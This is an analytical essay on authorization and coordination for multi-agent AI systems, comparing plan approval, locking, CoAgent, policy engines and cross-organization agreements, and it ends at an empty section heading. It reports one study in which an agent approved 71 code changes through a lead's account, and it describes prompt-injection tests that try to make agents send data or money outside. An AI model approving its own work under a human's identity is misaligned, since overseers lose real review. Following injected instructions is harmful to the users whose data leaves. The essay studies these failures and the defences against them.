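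Experimental evidence on how people handle plans is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants who took part in planning and execution could repair weak plans and fix errors. But their involvement did not make their trust more accurate, apparently because plausible plans misled them, and in some tasks it made the plans worse. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its planning errors are weak evidence about current agents. Better models could make people's trust even less accurate if the errors that remain are more plausible.

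How a system asks for approval also affects whether people catch errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors such as a missing step. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions were the most effective at stopping people from accepting faulty work, and they didn't add to mental effort. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, though, so asking reviewers which questions they prefer may not identify the ones that work. Participants also saw a finished draft with each plan, whereas someone approving a server shutdown in advance would have no finished result to look at.

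Once work is under way, some reviewers rely on the plan too much. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), five developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and checked it instead of the code. Checking only the plan saves effort, but it cannot reveal where the agent departed from it. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), by contrast, developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, which would be much harder with ten agents working at once.

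One argument for approving plans is that people might review a single plan more carefully than a long series of actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. It also hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows, but leaves this for future studies to test.

A record of approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed anything. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup where each change to the main code needed approval from someone other than its author. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval for 71 was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Approvals need to go through a channel that the agents cannot use.

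### Why approved plans go stale

Suppose an engineer approves the replica plans at 6 p.m., and agent 1 is due to start at 1 a.m. At midnight, R2 crashes. Agent 1's plan has not changed and the approval is genuine, but the plan's first step would now take the whole database down. The gap between check and use was four seconds in the earlier outage and is seven hours here.

A plan can also become outdated because the company changes its policy, somebody approves a conflicting plan, or the agent has to change what it is doing. Bui's agent makes a new plan when it gets unexpected results, so the approved plan no longer describes what it will do. Asking the user to approve each new plan would keep the approval current, but it would bring back the frequent interruptions that approving a plan was meant to avoid.

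Zhu and Wang deal with this by numbering the versions of the policy, the relevant state and the plan. When the policy or a relevant fact changes, the system suspends the work and cancels any reservations based on the old version. The agent can continue only after the checker has re-examined the rest of the selected path. In the example, R2's crash would suspend agent 1 before it took R1 offline, if the system had received news of the crash.

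The root task has to declare which facts are relevant. If it leaves out R2's status, the crash will not suspend anything. If it declares too many facts, unrelated changes will keep interrupting the work, and the agent may make little progress on a busy system. Zhu and Wang accept that a system that blocks whatever it cannot verify may also block legitimate work.

Even a plan that is still current needs checks while it runs, because the agent may depart from it and some arguments, such as the recipient of a message, may not be known until then. CaMeLoT therefore passes every plan it accepts to CaMeL, which can still refuse a call. OpenDev keeps its approval rules for individual commands after the user has approved a plan, and it checks whether the agent's last reading of a file is out of date before the agent edits it.

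## What does coordinating agents at run time add?

Coordination controls order, reserve or reconcile the actions of several agents while they work. These controls can handle conflicts that no plan would have revealed because the agents had not yet decided what to do. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a conflict on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. Another had to prepare a trial copy of one service. The copy had to run the same version as the original and would later receive a little of the customers' traffic.

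1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the bad version. The trial copy does not exist yet.
2. The release agent looks up the version of the original service, which is still the bad one.
3. The release agent creates the trial copy with that version.
4. The repair agent repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents report success, but the trial copy still runs the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would now run the good version. The result is not serializable, because running the agents one at a time, in either order, would not produce it.

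Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because these agents already changed different objects and the release agent's mistake came from what it read. Giving each agent a private copy and merging the copies at the end works for files, but nobody can copy a live cluster and merge it back.

### Locking, retrying and undoing

Two-phase locking prevents the error. An agent may not take a new lock once it has released one, and agents usually keep all their locks until they finish. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other agents. When two agents conflict over an item, the one that locks it first goes first, and the rule against taking new locks after a release keeps their order the same for every item they conflict over. The outcome therefore matches running the agents one after another.

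In the cluster example, the two agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The repair agent had locked the whole list of services, so the release agent could not add its trial copy. The release agent had locked the service it had looked up, so the repair agent could not repair it. The system undid the release agent's work, and that agent had to wait for the repair agent to finish before starting again. The two jobs took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other.

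Optimistic control, such as S-Bus, checks for conflicts only when an agent saves its work. In its classic form, an agent's changes stay in a private buffer until the agent finishes. If anything the agent read has changed by then, the system discards all the agent's changes and the agent starts again. In the same example, this threw away about 32 seconds of the release agent's work, and the two jobs took 63.7 seconds.

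The long reasoning that makes locks costly for agents makes retries costly too. It gives other agents more time to change what an agent has read, as Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026). Suppose such changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. An attempt that lasts *t* minutes then avoids a conflict with this probability:

*e*^(−*t*/10)

If one change occurs every ten minutes on average, a ten-millisecond transaction almost never fails. A five-minute job succeeds 61% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average, and a 30-minute job succeeds 5% of the time and needs about 20 attempts. The rate of change here is invented, but the average number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the job whatever the rate.

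Agents also can't use a private buffer when they have to change a live system to see the result. A saga, which database researchers proposed in 1987, needs no buffer. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating action that reverses it. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) draws on this tradition in requiring a compensating action for every write. The system often has to prepare that action before the step runs, because the step may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database must first save its contents.

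Compensation restores an earlier state, but it cannot change what happened in between. Other agents may already have acted on the temporary state, and bringing R2 back online does not undo the minutes of service customers lost. Lyu and colleagues treat some actions, such as emailing an outsider or making a payment, as irreversible.

### CoAgent: telling agents about conflicts

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on the idea that a language model, unlike a database transaction, can work out whether a conflict matters to its job. CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools. Before the agents start, it ranks them, and it aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. It follows four rules:

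- **Reads.** An agent receives the changes made by agents ranked before it, but not those made by agents ranked after it.
- **Writes.** A change takes effect immediately. If it arrives after a change that should have followed it, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked change, applies the earlier-ranked one and restores the order.
- **Notifications.** When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it.
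- **Irreversible actions.** These wait until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

In the cluster example, CoAgent notified the release agent as soon as the repair agent changed the version of the original service. The release agent corrected the version of its trial copy and kept the rest of its work. Both jobs were complete after 32.8 seconds.

The main test used ten workloads with two agents each. Five came from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, where agents repair faults in a live cluster. The tasks in these benchmarks do not conflict, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a conflicting task for the second agent in each workload. They ran every method ten times per workload and counted a trial as correct if the result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

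| Method | Speed (one after the other = 1) | Tokens used (one after the other = 1) | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | Only 13% of trials were correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | more than 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | About 5% fewer correct trials than one after the other |

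CoAgent kept most of the speed of running agents without coordination and nearly all the correctness of running them one at a time. Coordination would help less where agents rarely conflict. The test never involved more than two agents.

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's final result is serializable, but the proof assumes that a notified agent always judges correctly what the change affects. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notification and wrongly decided that it did not matter. The reliability of CoAgent's advice to agents is therefore measured, not guaranteed. With only 100 trials, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. At 5%, a company with 20 such conflicts a night would expect about one bad result a night. The agents used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better but did not test this.

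The proof also covers only the state after all the agents have finished, so it doesn't rule out both replicas being offline while the agents are still working. Suppose agent 1 ranks before agent 2, and agent 2 has already taken R2 offline. Agent 1 asks whether R2 is up. CoAgent must leave out the changes of later-ranked agents, and for some queries, such as a list of running programs, it does this by returning a saved earlier answer. If it handles this query the same way, it reports that R2 is up. Agent 1 then takes R1 offline, and customers lose the database. CoAgent notifies agent 2, which brings R2 back, and the final state is correct, but the company's rule forbids even a one-minute outage.

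The company could avoid this by labelling a shutdown as irreversible. Agent 2's shutdown would then wait until agent 1 had finished its whole job, including bringing R1 back. The rule would hold, but agent 2 would have to wait even on nights when agent 1 never touches R1.

CoAgent also needs tools to declare what they read and change. It cannot determine this for a general command line, so a separate agent with read-only access to the system builds tools that include these declarations. On 71 repair tasks, this agent built 25 tools. An agent using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using an ordinary command line. This shows that declared tools can be practical, but the comparison used single agents and so did not test conflicts between agents. If a tool's declaration omits an effect, CoAgent sends no notification about that effect.

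### What builders of coding agents report

Developers most often run many agents on the same material when programming. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads a file and writes code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function. The two agents change different files, so a tool that merges text line by line finds no conflict, but the program no longer works.

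Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a coding system that gives each agent a separate working copy and tests the work when merging it. CAID scored 63.3% with separate copies. Without them it scored 55.5%, slightly worse than the 57.2% scored by a single agent. Yang and colleagues also argue that many failures described as poor communication are really conflicts over shared data. They probably overestimate how many, because they attribute whole categories of failure to such conflicts, including every case in which agents worked at cross purposes.

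Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried several of these methods while running large groups of agents on one project. With locks, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Agents failed while holding locks, tried to take locks they already held, and changed the shared coordination file without taking the lock. In another report, Cursor says that "more prompting didn't help" and that agents rarely used a tool for waiting on each other's work.

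A check outside the agents could have prevented one of these faults by rejecting changes to the file from any agent that did not hold the lock, but it could not have prevented the waiting.

Cursor then switched to optimistic control, in which a write failed if the data had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead. Optimistic control may have encouraged this, since small changes are less likely to conflict, though Cursor attributes it to the lack of hierarchy among the agents.

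According to Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its next design had planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decide at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Hundreds of agents working at once wrote over a million lines of code. These are a builder's observations without a controlled comparison, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from the planners.

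An engineer at Anthropic used a simpler arrangement without a central planner. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder called "current_tasks". Git, which held the shared code, normally rejects an update from a copy that lacks the latest shared changes. So if two agents claim the same task, the second must fetch the first one's claim before publishing its own. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the design works with any atomic method of claiming tasks and any method of keeping the agents' files separate.

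A claim of this kind prevents two agents from working on the same task, but agents with different tasks may still need to change the same function, and the claim doesn't lock the code. An agent that crashes can also leave its claim behind, as with the maintenance slot.

### Shared state for a whole fleet

A policy engine can also coordinate agents by basing each decision on what all of them have done. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function with four inputs:

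*π*(*agent*, *path*, *next action*, *Σ*) → a number from 0 to 1

The path is everything the agent has done so far on its task, and *Σ* is a record that the engine keeps for all the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the next action would violate the policy. Ordinary permissions are a special case that ignores the path and *Σ*.

Their example is a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. *Σ* records which side's data the advisory agent has accessed, so the engine can block any action that involves the other side. In this simple case, the agent's own path contains the same fact. *Σ* becomes necessary when the confidential data reaches the agent through another agent.

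With several policies, the engine combines their results:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *π*ₘ)

Depending on *v*, it lets the action through, pauses it, or blocks it and ends the task. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same suspicious email, the combined figure is 0.75, even though the second policy has added no information.

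Kaptein and colleagues also want to limit the expected number of violations across the fleet, but they count only the score at each task's last step. Under their own rule against leaks, an action scores above 0 only if it sends data outside. The engine might block an agent from emailing out secret data, but if the email got through and the agent then saved a log entry as its last step, the task would add nothing to the fleet's risk figure.

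The paper contains no experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work. The implementation's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but they are not yet tested probabilities. Updates to its shared record reach all parts of the system only after a delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it "may miss violations in high-concurrency edge cases". That would be a serious problem for the replicas, whose rule requires the engine to decide and update *Σ* in one atomic step. They accept that the most sensitive rules may need such strict consistency, which would require more coordination.

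### Budgets and forbidden combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a more specific kind of shared state. When a user starts a session, the system fixes six limits: how far agents may delegate, how much they may affect in total, how many irreversible actions they may take, how sensitive the data may be, how far they may combine different domains, and how much computing they may use. As under Tripathi and colleagues' basic rule, a sub-agent never starts with more than its parent had left. Muruaga's theorem about this rule compares only positions along a single chain of delegation, so it does not by itself ensure that two sub-agents on separate chains stay within a joint limit.

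The system also keeps a list of forbidden combinations of action types. The simplest are pairs, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Once a session contains one of the two actions, the check blocks the other, whichever came first. An agent that has already sent an outside message therefore cannot read confidential data, even though that order would leak nothing. The user's declared purpose can lift the ban on a particular pair.

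Pairs miss longer combinations. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, writes its contents into a new document and sends the document to a colleague who may not see them. The company cannot forbid any of the three pairs involved:

- Reading and writing is how agents prepare reports.
- Writing and sending internally is how they share notes.
- Reading and sending internally is how they answer colleagues' questions.

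If a list of forbidden pairs allows every pair in a combination, it allows the whole combination, so allowing all three pairs also allows the leak. Muruaga therefore also forbids longer sequences, in this case read, write, then send internally. The check records the session's actions in order and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if other actions came in between.

For the same reason, sequences of three miss combinations of four. Listing every dangerous set of five among the ten agents that each take ten servers offline would require 252 rules, while a running total requires one.

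Muruaga tested the design by inserting an attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result did not depend on whether the attacker could fool the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the design cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100% to zero. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the check blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. The proof that the system prevents forbidden outcomes also assumes that the list is complete. Muruaga wrote the lists for these benchmarks, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about how complete a company's own list would be.

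Many attacks need only one action, so rules about combinations of actions cannot catch them. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of attempts to do direct harm still succeeded. The protection also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points with simulated human approval for some actions.

The design has two limits as a way to coordinate agents. First, the history covers only one session, so the check doesn't stop an agent that reads in one session and sends in another, as Muruaga's test confirmed. Second, actions are never removed from the history during a session. If the company gave the two shutdowns separate types and forbade the pair, the check would keep R1 and R2 from being offline together. But it would also stop agent 2 from taking R2 offline after R1 was running again, so only one replica could be updated in that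 session. The proof also requires the system to decide on actions one at a time.

### Agreements without a shared controller

All these systems need someone to run the shared record, which may be impossible when the agents belong to different organizations. Hospitals studying a rare disease together may not accept a single controller or want to show each other all their rules. For example, a rule that a researcher must prove a named patient's consent before opening a file of cancer records reveals something about that patient.

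Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, describe a framework for such cases. The organizations adopt a few agreements, which they expect to change rarely. Everything else consists of statements that each agent makes in its own name and sends only to those who need them. An agent that wants to act has to attach a set of these messages as its justification. The action is permitted if it meets three conditions:

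1. It rests on an agreement that is currently in force.
2. The authors of all the attached messages really did state them.
3. The messages together form a valid policy. In the language that Esterhuyse and colleagues use, this means that no rule in them produces an error.

Suppose the agreement forbids processing a hospital's records without the hospital's consent. To justify an action, a researcher's agent attaches the agreement, the hospital's statement of consent and a statement of what the agent will do. Anyone who receives the action can check this justification without knowing any other rules. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that a permitted action stays permitted whatever statements agents add later, as long as the agreement used to justify it remains in force. An auditor therefore cannot use a later statement to condemn an action that was permitted at the time.

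This stability helps with audits but not with mutual exclusion. The three conditions depend on the attached messages and the agreements, not on what other agents are doing. If two organizations each ran one replica, both could attach a genuine statement that the other replica was online, and both shutdowns would be permitted. Agents could also keep using these statements after they stopped being true, because JustAct never withdraws a statement.

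The organizations could instead name the current holder of the maintenance slot in an agreement. In the implementation Esterhuyse and colleagues describe, all agents keep the same list of agreements, so they would agree on the holder. But they would all have to synchronize at every handover, and reducing synchronization is a main purpose of the design.

### What each mechanism secures

The entries in the table apply when every relevant action passes through the mechanism and somebody has described the resources and limits correctly. "Progress" means every waiting agent eventually gets its turn.

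| Mechanism | Mutual exclusion | Deadlock freedom | Progress | Collective limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase locking | Yes, for whatever it locks | No, it has to detect deadlocks and undo work | Only if agents finish and restarted agents eventually succeed | Yes, if agents lock the running total |
| Optimistic control | For data in the buffer, not for effects outside it | Yes, agents do not wait for locks | No, an agent may have to retry forever | For data in the buffer |
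| Compensation alone | No | No | No | No, it can only correct an excess afterwards |
| CoAgent | In the final state if agents judge notifications correctly; throughout only for actions it treats as irreversible | Yes, agents wait only for those ranked earlier | Only if earlier-ranked agents finish | As for mutual exclusion |
| Task claims | For the task, not for the code | Yes, if an agent claims one task at a time | No, a crashed agent may keep its claim | No |
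| Central planner | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Fleet-wide policy engine | Yes, if it decides and updates its record atomically | Only with an added rule, such as a fixed locking order | No | Yes, if it decides and updates its record atomically |
| Budgets and forbidden combinations | Only by banning the second action for the whole session | No | No | Yes, within one session |
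| JustAct | Not by itself | No | No | Not by itself |

Combining mechanisms can fill some of these gaps but can also create new ones. Suppose the company uses both the maintenance slot and CoAgent, and labels shutdowns as irreversible. Agent 2 reserves the slot first and asks to take R2 offline. CoAgent makes agent 2 wait until agent 1, which ranks earlier, has finished. But agent 1 cannot finish without the slot, which agent 2 holds. Neither the single slot nor CoAgent could produce this deadlock alone. To prevent it, the company would have to hand out the slot in CoAgent's ranking order.

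## Should authorization extend beyond single actions?

A company that wants at least one database replica running at all times can write that rule into its authorization system or leave it to a separate coordinator. Fatmi favours the separate coordinator and rules out plan-level authorization even as a future extension to Faramesh. But independent decisions about single actions cannot uphold rules that concern several agents at once.

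To extend authorization beyond single actions, the company could approve a plan and let the agent carry it out without further checks, or it could approve the plan and still check each action just before it runs. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two designs as one.

### Fatmi's three reasons against authorizing plans

According to Fatmi, a system that authorizes plans would have to do three things, each of which breaks a principle of the design:

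- judge actions that have not happened yet, which breaks determinism;
- order or synchronize agents globally, which violates transport independence;
- roll back agents' reasoning, which violates their autonomy.

A simple design puts these reasons to the test. At 6 p.m., agents 1 and 2 submit their maintenance plans as lists of tool calls. A fixed program, with no language model in it, computes a verdict:

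*V* = *C*(*plans*, *P*, *S*₀)

*S*₀ is the state at 6 p.m. The verdict *V* is "pass" only if the plans require agent 1 to bring R1 back online before agent 2 takes R2 offline. The system adds *V* to the state. When an agent later requests step *A*ᵢ at time *t*, Faramesh computes its usual decision, *B*(*A*ᵢ, *P*, *S*ₜ). The policy permits a shutdown only if *V* is "pass", the shutdown is the next step in the plans, and the other replica is up at time *t*.

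Faramesh already has a way to use a plan verdict, because its policies can use outside signals, such as human approvals and third-party statements, once these are part of the state. Fatmi also allows an extension called predictive gating, in which a program estimates an action's risk from past records and the policy takes the estimate into account. If the estimate is missing, the action does not run. A plan verdict could work the same way.

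The program *C* is deterministic in Fatmi's sense, because it always gives the same verdict on the same plans, policy and state. If R2 crashes at midnight, the earlier verdict is out of date, but the check at 1 a.m. reads the new state and blocks the action that would take R1 offline.

Faramesh also evaluates hypothetical cases when an auditor replays an old action under a different policy or state. Fatmi argues that the result matches the decision the system would have made in those circumstances. If evaluating hypothetical actions broke determinism, replay would break it too. The objection does hold against a design in which the evening's approval is enough to let agent 1 act at 1 a.m., because that decision would ignore everything that had happened since.

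Transport independence means that a decision does not depend on which protocol carried the request. Agents use several protocols, including MCP, which connects them to tools, and A2A, which connects them to each other. In the test design, the order between the agents is a fact in the state, and the policy reads it the same way whatever protocol they use.

The order also does not have to be global, since the company needs to order only two shutdowns. Faramesh already puts all decision records in a single order within each tenant, which is an organization with its own policies and state on a shared installation. This shows that ordering within one company is compatible with the design, although it does not prevent races. An order across all organizations would be much harder to maintain, so Fatmi has good reason to avoid it.

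The autonomy objection concerns systems that return a model to an earlier point in its reasoning. A plan check does not need to do this. It refuses the plan and the agent writes another, just as an agent has to reconsider when Faramesh refuses a single action.

Some coordination methods do interfere with reasoning. Yang and colleagues discuss stopping an agent while it is reasoning if another agent changes something it has read. They also suggest saving the model's KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. The system could then return the agent to a point before the conflict. Fatmi's objection applies to these methods, but it is not clear that they do any harm. An agent that would have spent ten more minutes reasoning from outdated facts loses little by being stopped.

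Fatmi's reasons therefore count against replacing the check on each action with plan approval, but not against adding a plan check before it. Another of Fatmi's arguments supports this distinction. An agent may retry a failed step or call a tool outside its plan, so coordinating plans cannot control what agents do unless something also checks their actions.

### Practical objections

A plan check adds code that the company has to trust. Faramesh's trusted parts are the translator, the decision function and the log. The test design adds the program *C* and a description of what each tool does. If *C* wrongly passes a plan, the ordinary permission rules still apply, so the company loses only the protection *C* was meant to add. If *C* wrongly rejects a plan, the work has to wait, which is usually just a nuisance but could prolong an outage if the plan was to bring R1 back online.

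Using a language model to review plans would require less programming but would be less dependable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. A reviewing model may therefore miss the planning model's mistake.

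A shared check is also a central point of failure. Faramesh can run on several machines, but they act as one authority, and if they cannot produce a decision, no action runs. Faramesh has this weakness even without a plan check, but a shared record for coordination adds to it.

Refusing every action during a failure is not always safe. Suppose Faramesh crashes while R1 is offline for its update. Agent 1 cannot get permission to bring R1 back, and if R2 then crashes, customers lose access to the database. The company could avoid this by issuing the permit to restore R1 together with the permit to shut it down. Faramesh's permits can be valid for a set period, so the restore permit could last until morning, and it would work during the failure if R1's controller could verify it without contacting Faramesh. But this is a form of advance approval, which Fatmi also excludes, and following that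 exclusion strictly here would make an outage more likely.

The check itself adds little delay. In Fatmi's test, 95% of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. If the model takes ten seconds to choose each action, a check of that length adds about 0.1%. Waiting for other agents can take far longer. Yang and colleagues cite the MegaAgent system, which took 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel and 4,505 seconds when they did not. They present this as evidence that managing concurrent work matters, but it also shows how much time can be lost by making agents take turns when they don't need to.

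How much harmless work a coordinator refuses depends partly on what it locks. Yang and colleagues compare locking a whole file with locking each function in it. A file lock stops two agents from editing unrelated functions at the same time. Function locks let both continue, but they require more record-keeping and can miss a change in one function that breaks another. A company can limit both the refused work and the record-keeping by coordinating only the resources that a known rule covers. Agents that debate a question, for example, mostly write their own arguments, so they need little coordination.

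Finally, a broad approval can hide details. An engineer who approves "update both replicas tonight" has not examined each command. Reid and colleagues warn of a gap between what a person meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it while working. Among other controls, they list checking authorization again at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff to another agent. This is a strong argument against replacing those checks with approval of the plan, and a weaker one against using both. However, people may examine later requests less carefully once they have approved the plan.

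### The case for going further

The logical case for extending authorization beyond single actions starts with rules, such as the replica rule, that separate checks can enforce only by also forbidding safe combinations of actions. Avoiding this requires connecting the decisions about the two agents. The maintenance slot does so without information about either agent's later steps, so a plan check is not necessary.

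Reviewing plans is useful when the right decision depends on what agents will do later, or when a late refusal would waste a lot of work. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a group of agents in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticized the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Those flaws affected whether the plan would work, not whether anyone had authorized it, but they are still a reason to examine plans before agents act on them.

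In a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang and colleagues argue that frameworks for running groups of agents should detect conflicts, isolate agents from each other's unfinished work and control access to shared resources. They do not ask for broader authorization. Their argument covers agents that read or change shared data during long periods of reasoning, and they accept that agents with separate inputs face less risk.

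Yang and colleagues draw part of their evidence from Silo-Bench, a benchmark for groups of agents. In 37.2% of failures, agents submitted an answer too early, and in another 29.9% they failed to agree. Yang and colleagues attribute both problems to poor control of concurrent work. This is plausible for early answers, which a system could prevent by making every agent report before any submits. It is less convincing for failures to agree, because agents can disagree even when they all have the same up-to-date facts.

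CodeR, a system of coding agents, solved 22% of its tasks with a graph showing which pieces of work depended on others, and 10% without it. The graph may have prevented conflicts, but it may also have helped agents decide what to do next.

Yang and colleagues and Reid and colleagues draw on the same study of why groups of agents fail, but they interpret it differently. Roughly a third of the failures involved agents working at cross purposes. Yang and colleagues count these as conflicts over shared data, while Reid and colleagues describe them as failures of communication, such as drifting away from the task, withholding information or not asking for clarification. Locking the data would not make an agent ask for clarification, so Reid and colleagues suggest that agents pass work on through forms with fixed fields. In their example, an assistant asks a second agent to book a flight but leaves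 out the departure airport. If the request is free text, the second agent guesses and books from the wrong city, whereas with a form it sees the empty field and asks.

### Will better models coordinate unaided?

Yang and colleagues answer four objections to their proposal. One is that sufficiently capable models will resolve conflicts themselves, for instance by talking to each other. Yang and colleagues reply that a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are.

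A small calculation shows what is right about this reply. Suppose each pair of agents has a probability *p* of coming into conflict during a job, independently of the other pairs. With *n* agents, the probability of at least one conflict is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

If *p* is 1%, the probability of at least one conflict is 36% for 10 agents and 99% for 30. But a conflict does harm only if nobody resolves it. If the models notice and resolve 95% of conflicts, the probability that at least one remains is about 20% for 30 agents and 92% for 100. Better models therefore allow larger groups, but they do not remove the problem. Dividing the work so that most agents share nothing would also reduce the risk. The 1% and 95% are invented.

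Yang and colleagues also reply that robust coordination would require training data that does not exist. This argument is weak, because elsewhere in the paper they propose creating such data and training models on it. Their better argument is that nobody can audit or debug coordination that exists only in a model's learned behaviour. Even if agents had avoided every conflict so far, the company would have no rule it could inspect and no assurance that the next version of the model would do as well.

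### Are existing database methods enough?

A second objection is that databases already have the necessary methods. Yang and colleagues reply that agents reason for a long time, so locks cause long waits and retries repeat a lot of work, and that agents do not behave the same way every time. They therefore want to adapt database methods to agents. For example, a system that rejects an agent's change could tell it which function another agent has just edited, so that it can adjust its work. A database would often report only that the transaction had failed.

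The reply is convincing when an agent would have to lock everything it reads throughout a long job. It is much less convincing for a narrow rule like the one for the maintenance slot, which an ordinary database can enforce. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend building on databases and version control systems, which already offer well-tested guarantees. So the disagreement is mainly about how much of an agent's work a system should protect in this way.

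They also argue that eventual agreement between copies of shared data is not enough, because the copies can agree on a bad result. For example, by morning every copy of the maintenance log might correctly record that both replicas were offline at 1 a.m. They answer the remaining objection, that software developers already have suitable tools, by saying that those tools are a good start but do not yet give agents clear rules for isolation, validation and undoing work.

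### Two layers that share state

Fatmi disagrees with Yang and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Fatmi calls coordination and authorization "orthogonal concerns" and allows a coordinator to use Faramesh's decisions, as long as it does not replace them. Yang and colleagues want a coordinator but do not propose abolishing permission checks. Both positions are compatible with a two-layer system in which authorization determines whether an agent may take an action and coordination determines when it can do so without conflicting with other agents.

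Separating authorization from coordination lets the authorization check stay small and repeatable while the coordinator manages queues and timing. It also prevents a fault in the coordinator from giving an agent a permission that the authorization check would refuse.

But the layers cannot work independently. If an administrator withdraws agent 1's authority while R1 is offline, Faramesh blocks the command that would bring R1 back, and the coordinator keeps the maintenance slot occupied because R1 is down. Agent 2 then cannot start, even though each layer is following its rules. To prevent this, the coordinator must be notified that agent 1 has lost its authority and must reassign the job of restoring R1.

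For the replicas, the two layers could work together as follows:

1. Authorization checks whether the agent may request the slot. Otherwise, an agent with no right to touch the replicas could block maintenance all night.
2. The coordinator reserves the slot.
3. Authorization checks the shutdown against the current state, including who holds the slot.
4. If authorization refuses the shutdown, the coordinator releases the slot, provided that the replica is running and no shutdown command is on its way.

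This order matters because if the agent obtained permission for the shutdown before waiting for the slot, the permission could be hours old by the time the agent acted. Both layers also need to use the same record of who holds the slot, since separate copies could differ and reopen the gap between check and use.

### Who owns the shared state?

A company can own the state its agents share, even if they work for different people. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry practitioners and found that firms rarely connect agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that divide up a task. But agents working for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code. If two agents try to book the last free meeting room, the company's booking system can decide which one gets it.

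Now suppose R1 and R2 belong to different companies that provide a joint service. Fatmi requires that no decision for one tenant depend on another tenant's policies, actions or state. This protects confidential information and simplifies audits, but it also forbids the check for R2 from using whether R1 is offline. Faramesh can therefore serve both companies but cannot enforce the exact replica rule across them.

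The companies could ask a neutral operator to run the maintenance slot and send each of them a signed statement about who holds it. Faramesh accepts statements from third parties. On a strict reading, this would still break the isolation rule, because the statement to one company depends on what the other has done. A company whose agent has to wait could also infer that the other is doing maintenance. The companies would have to agree that the shared rule is worth this disclosure.

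Fatmi allows organizations to exchange records of past decisions. A record can prove that a company authorized a shutdown, but the recipient must still decide on its own actions under its own policy. The record also does not show whether R1 is running now, so it cannot replace the slot.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings that affect who can own the state. Under singular governance, one organization controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or receive from a mediator. Open environments have no central authority. The neutral operator fits the federated setting, where the organizations can agree on who runs the slot, who may read it and who restores service after a failure.

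Without such an agreement, each company can enforce only rules about its own agents. The owners of R1 and R2 could still agree on fixed maintenance hours and check that their own agents follow them, but neither could make the other keep to those hours.

A company may also be wrong to assume that it controls all the agents in its system. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers may be dealing with customers' agents. The company then no longer has full control, even though it has not changed its own software.

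### What does official guidance offer?

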